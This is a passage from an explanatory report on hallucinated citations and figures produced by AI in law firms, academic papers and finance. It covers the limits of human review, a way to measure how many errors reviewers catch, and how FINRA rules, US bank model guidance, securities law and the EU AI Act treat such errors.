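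A written policy doesn't prevent these errors. Bloomberg Law's *Top Law Firm Apologizes to Bankruptcy Judge for AI Hallucination* (2026) reports that the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a US bankruptcy judge in April 2026 for a motion containing false citations. The firm trained its lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything", and required them in its manual to check every AI-generated citation independently. The errors still passed its internal review, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors*.

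Adding reviewers may not help much either. GPTZero examined more than 4,000 papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and found hallucinated citations in at least 53 of them, or about 1.3%. Fortune (2026) reports that each paper had passed three or more reviewers. If three reviewers each missed 30% of errors independently, 2.7% of errors would get past all three (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). But if every reviewer reads the argument and skips the reference list, they will all miss the same errors, however many reviewers there are.

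None of these cases measures the share of errors that reviewers miss. The NeurIPS count leaves out any false citations that reviewers caught, and scientific reviewers mostly judge the research, not the references. The cases also don't show that complacency was the cause, since the reviewers may have been short of time. To measure the share of errors missed, researchers would have to give reviewers documents with a known number of errors and vary how often the model is wrong.

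A firm can run a simple version of that experiment on its own staff. It could plant 20 wrong figures among several hundred correct ones, without telling reviewers which are wrong, and count how many they find. If they find 14, their recall is 70%, although with so few errors the true rate could be from about 48% to 85%. The firm would have to remove the planted errors before anything reached a client.

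The result would change the value of every detector whose flags a person reviews. The earlier estimate assumed that analysts notice every error they read, and so would catch 135 by checking the 200 answers a probe ranked as riskiest. If they notice only 70%, they would catch about 95.

In the Macabacus survey, 43% of analysts and associates said AI had made them more confident in their models and presentations, compared with 29% of vice presidents, directors and managing directors. Junior staff often produce the drafts, and they may check AI-generated work less carefully than their own before sending it to senior reviewers. Citations to a single table cell, which analysts in FinGround's pilot requested, may help by making each check quicker.

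### Brokers and securities filings in the United States

US securities regulators have mostly applied existing rules to AI instead of writing new ones. The SEC and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, have both said explicitly that firms' existing legal obligations still apply, according to *How Regulatory Enforcement Is Shaping AI Compliance on Wall Street* (Sallis, Mortimore and Kabalaoui, 2026). FINRA also put generative AI high on its 2026 agenda, according to *FINRA flags GenAI, cyber fraud, and sales practices in 2026 regulatory agenda* (InvestmentNews, 2025).

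Two of FINRA's rules matter most for hallucinations. Rule 2210 forbids brokers to make false or misleading statements to the public, whether a person or a language model wrote them. A qualified supervisor must approve most material for retail investors before the firm uses it. Messages to a single client usually don't need advance approval, but the firm must still supervise them. Rule 3110 requires firms to have a supervisory system, with written procedures, that is "reasonably designed" to achieve compliance.

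Neither rule requires a hallucination detector or sets a maximum error rate. After an error, the firm would have to show that its supervision was reasonable. A record of how many planted errors its reviewers caught would be better evidence of that than a policy requiring them to check everything.

Hamilton & Associates Law Group's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets It Wrong* (2026) warns that issuers, underwriters and lawyers remain responsible for securities filings when AI misreads a technical requirement. This is a law firm's view, but it is consistent with section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. Under that section, investors can sue a company over a materially false statement in the registration statement for a share offering without proving that the company knew it was false. Underwriters can defend themselves by showing that they made a reasonable investigation, which would be difficult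 if they had relied on a model without checking its output.

The rules differ for a 10-K. The chief executive and chief financial officer must each certify that, to their knowledge, the report contains no materially untrue statement. Investors who sue for fraud generally have to prove intent or recklessness. If Norvale's 10-K wrongly gave revenue as $412 million because a model wrote that figure and nobody checked it, a court might have to decide whether the failure to check was reckless.

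A person who takes financial advice directly from a chatbot may have less protection. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service settles disputes between consumers and financial firms. Its *Embracing AI's transformational impact on consumer complaints* warns that people who get wrong advice from unregulated AI platforms are unlikely to be able to rely on the Service for a resolution. The same wrong answer could therefore lead to compensation if a regulated adviser passed it on, but not if the customer got it directly from a chatbot.

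### Bank models

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance to US banks on the risk of relying on models. They told banks to keep an inventory of their models, document them and have them tested by people who had not built them. Testing included comparing a model's outputs with actual outcomes. The guidance made a bank's board and senior management responsible for the whole process, though it did not have the force of law.

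The 2011 guidance fits generative models awkwardly because it defined a model as a method that turns input data into "quantitative estimates". A program that predicts loan losses clearly qualifies. A chatbot that summarises a 10-K produces mostly prose, although a gross margin it calculates for the summary looks much like a quantitative estimate. The definition doesn't settle whether such a chatbot counts as a model, so a bank should ask its supervisor which current guidance covers its generative systems.

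Even where the approach applies, it tests the model rather than each answer. A validator might find that a system gets 3% of figures wrong and approve it for a particular use. The bank would still need another way to find the wrong figures. It would also need a way to report failures and stop the system. Crosman (2026) reports in *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* that a study by Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software to banks, found that 72% of banks lacked such controls.

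### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is the most specific of these rules, but it covers fewer financial uses than its reputation suggests. Its list of high-risk uses includes two that are specifically financial:

- assessing an individual's creditworthiness or setting their credit score, except to detect fraud
- assessing risk and setting prices for an individual's life or health insurance

The Act's high-risk list does not include answering an analyst's question about a company's filings or assessing a loan to a company. The FinGround paper presents its system partly as a way to meet the high-risk rules, but a firm that used it only to answer questions about 10-Ks would generally fall outside them. That would change if a bank used a language model to read a person's bank statements and help decide whether to lend to them.

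For high-risk systems, the Act divides duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider must manage risks, write technical documentation, build in automatic logging, achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and declare that level in the instructions. It must also design the system so that people can oversee it and override its output. The deployer must assign that oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, and keep the logs for at least six months.

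The Act also requires that the system allow its overseers to remain aware of their possible tendency to rely too much on its output. Awareness may not be enough, though, since Sullivan & Cromwell's lawyers had received explicit warnings.

As adopted in 2024, the Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. Firms should therefore take the date from the latest consolidated text of the Act rather than from older compliance guides. A company that breaches the duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A customer seeking compensation for a loss must rely on other laws.

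| | FINRA rules | 2011 US bank guidance | EU AI Act, high-risk uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting errors | No set method | Testing and monitoring of the model | Risk management and monitoring |
| Documentation | Written procedures and business records | Model inventory, design and test results | Technical documentation and logs |
| Human review | Approval of most retail material | Independent testing of the model | Trained people able to override the system |
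| Accuracy | No false or misleading statements | Comparison with actual outcomes | "Appropriate" level, declared by the provider |
| Who is responsible | The broker | The bank's board and management | The provider and the deployer, for separate duties |
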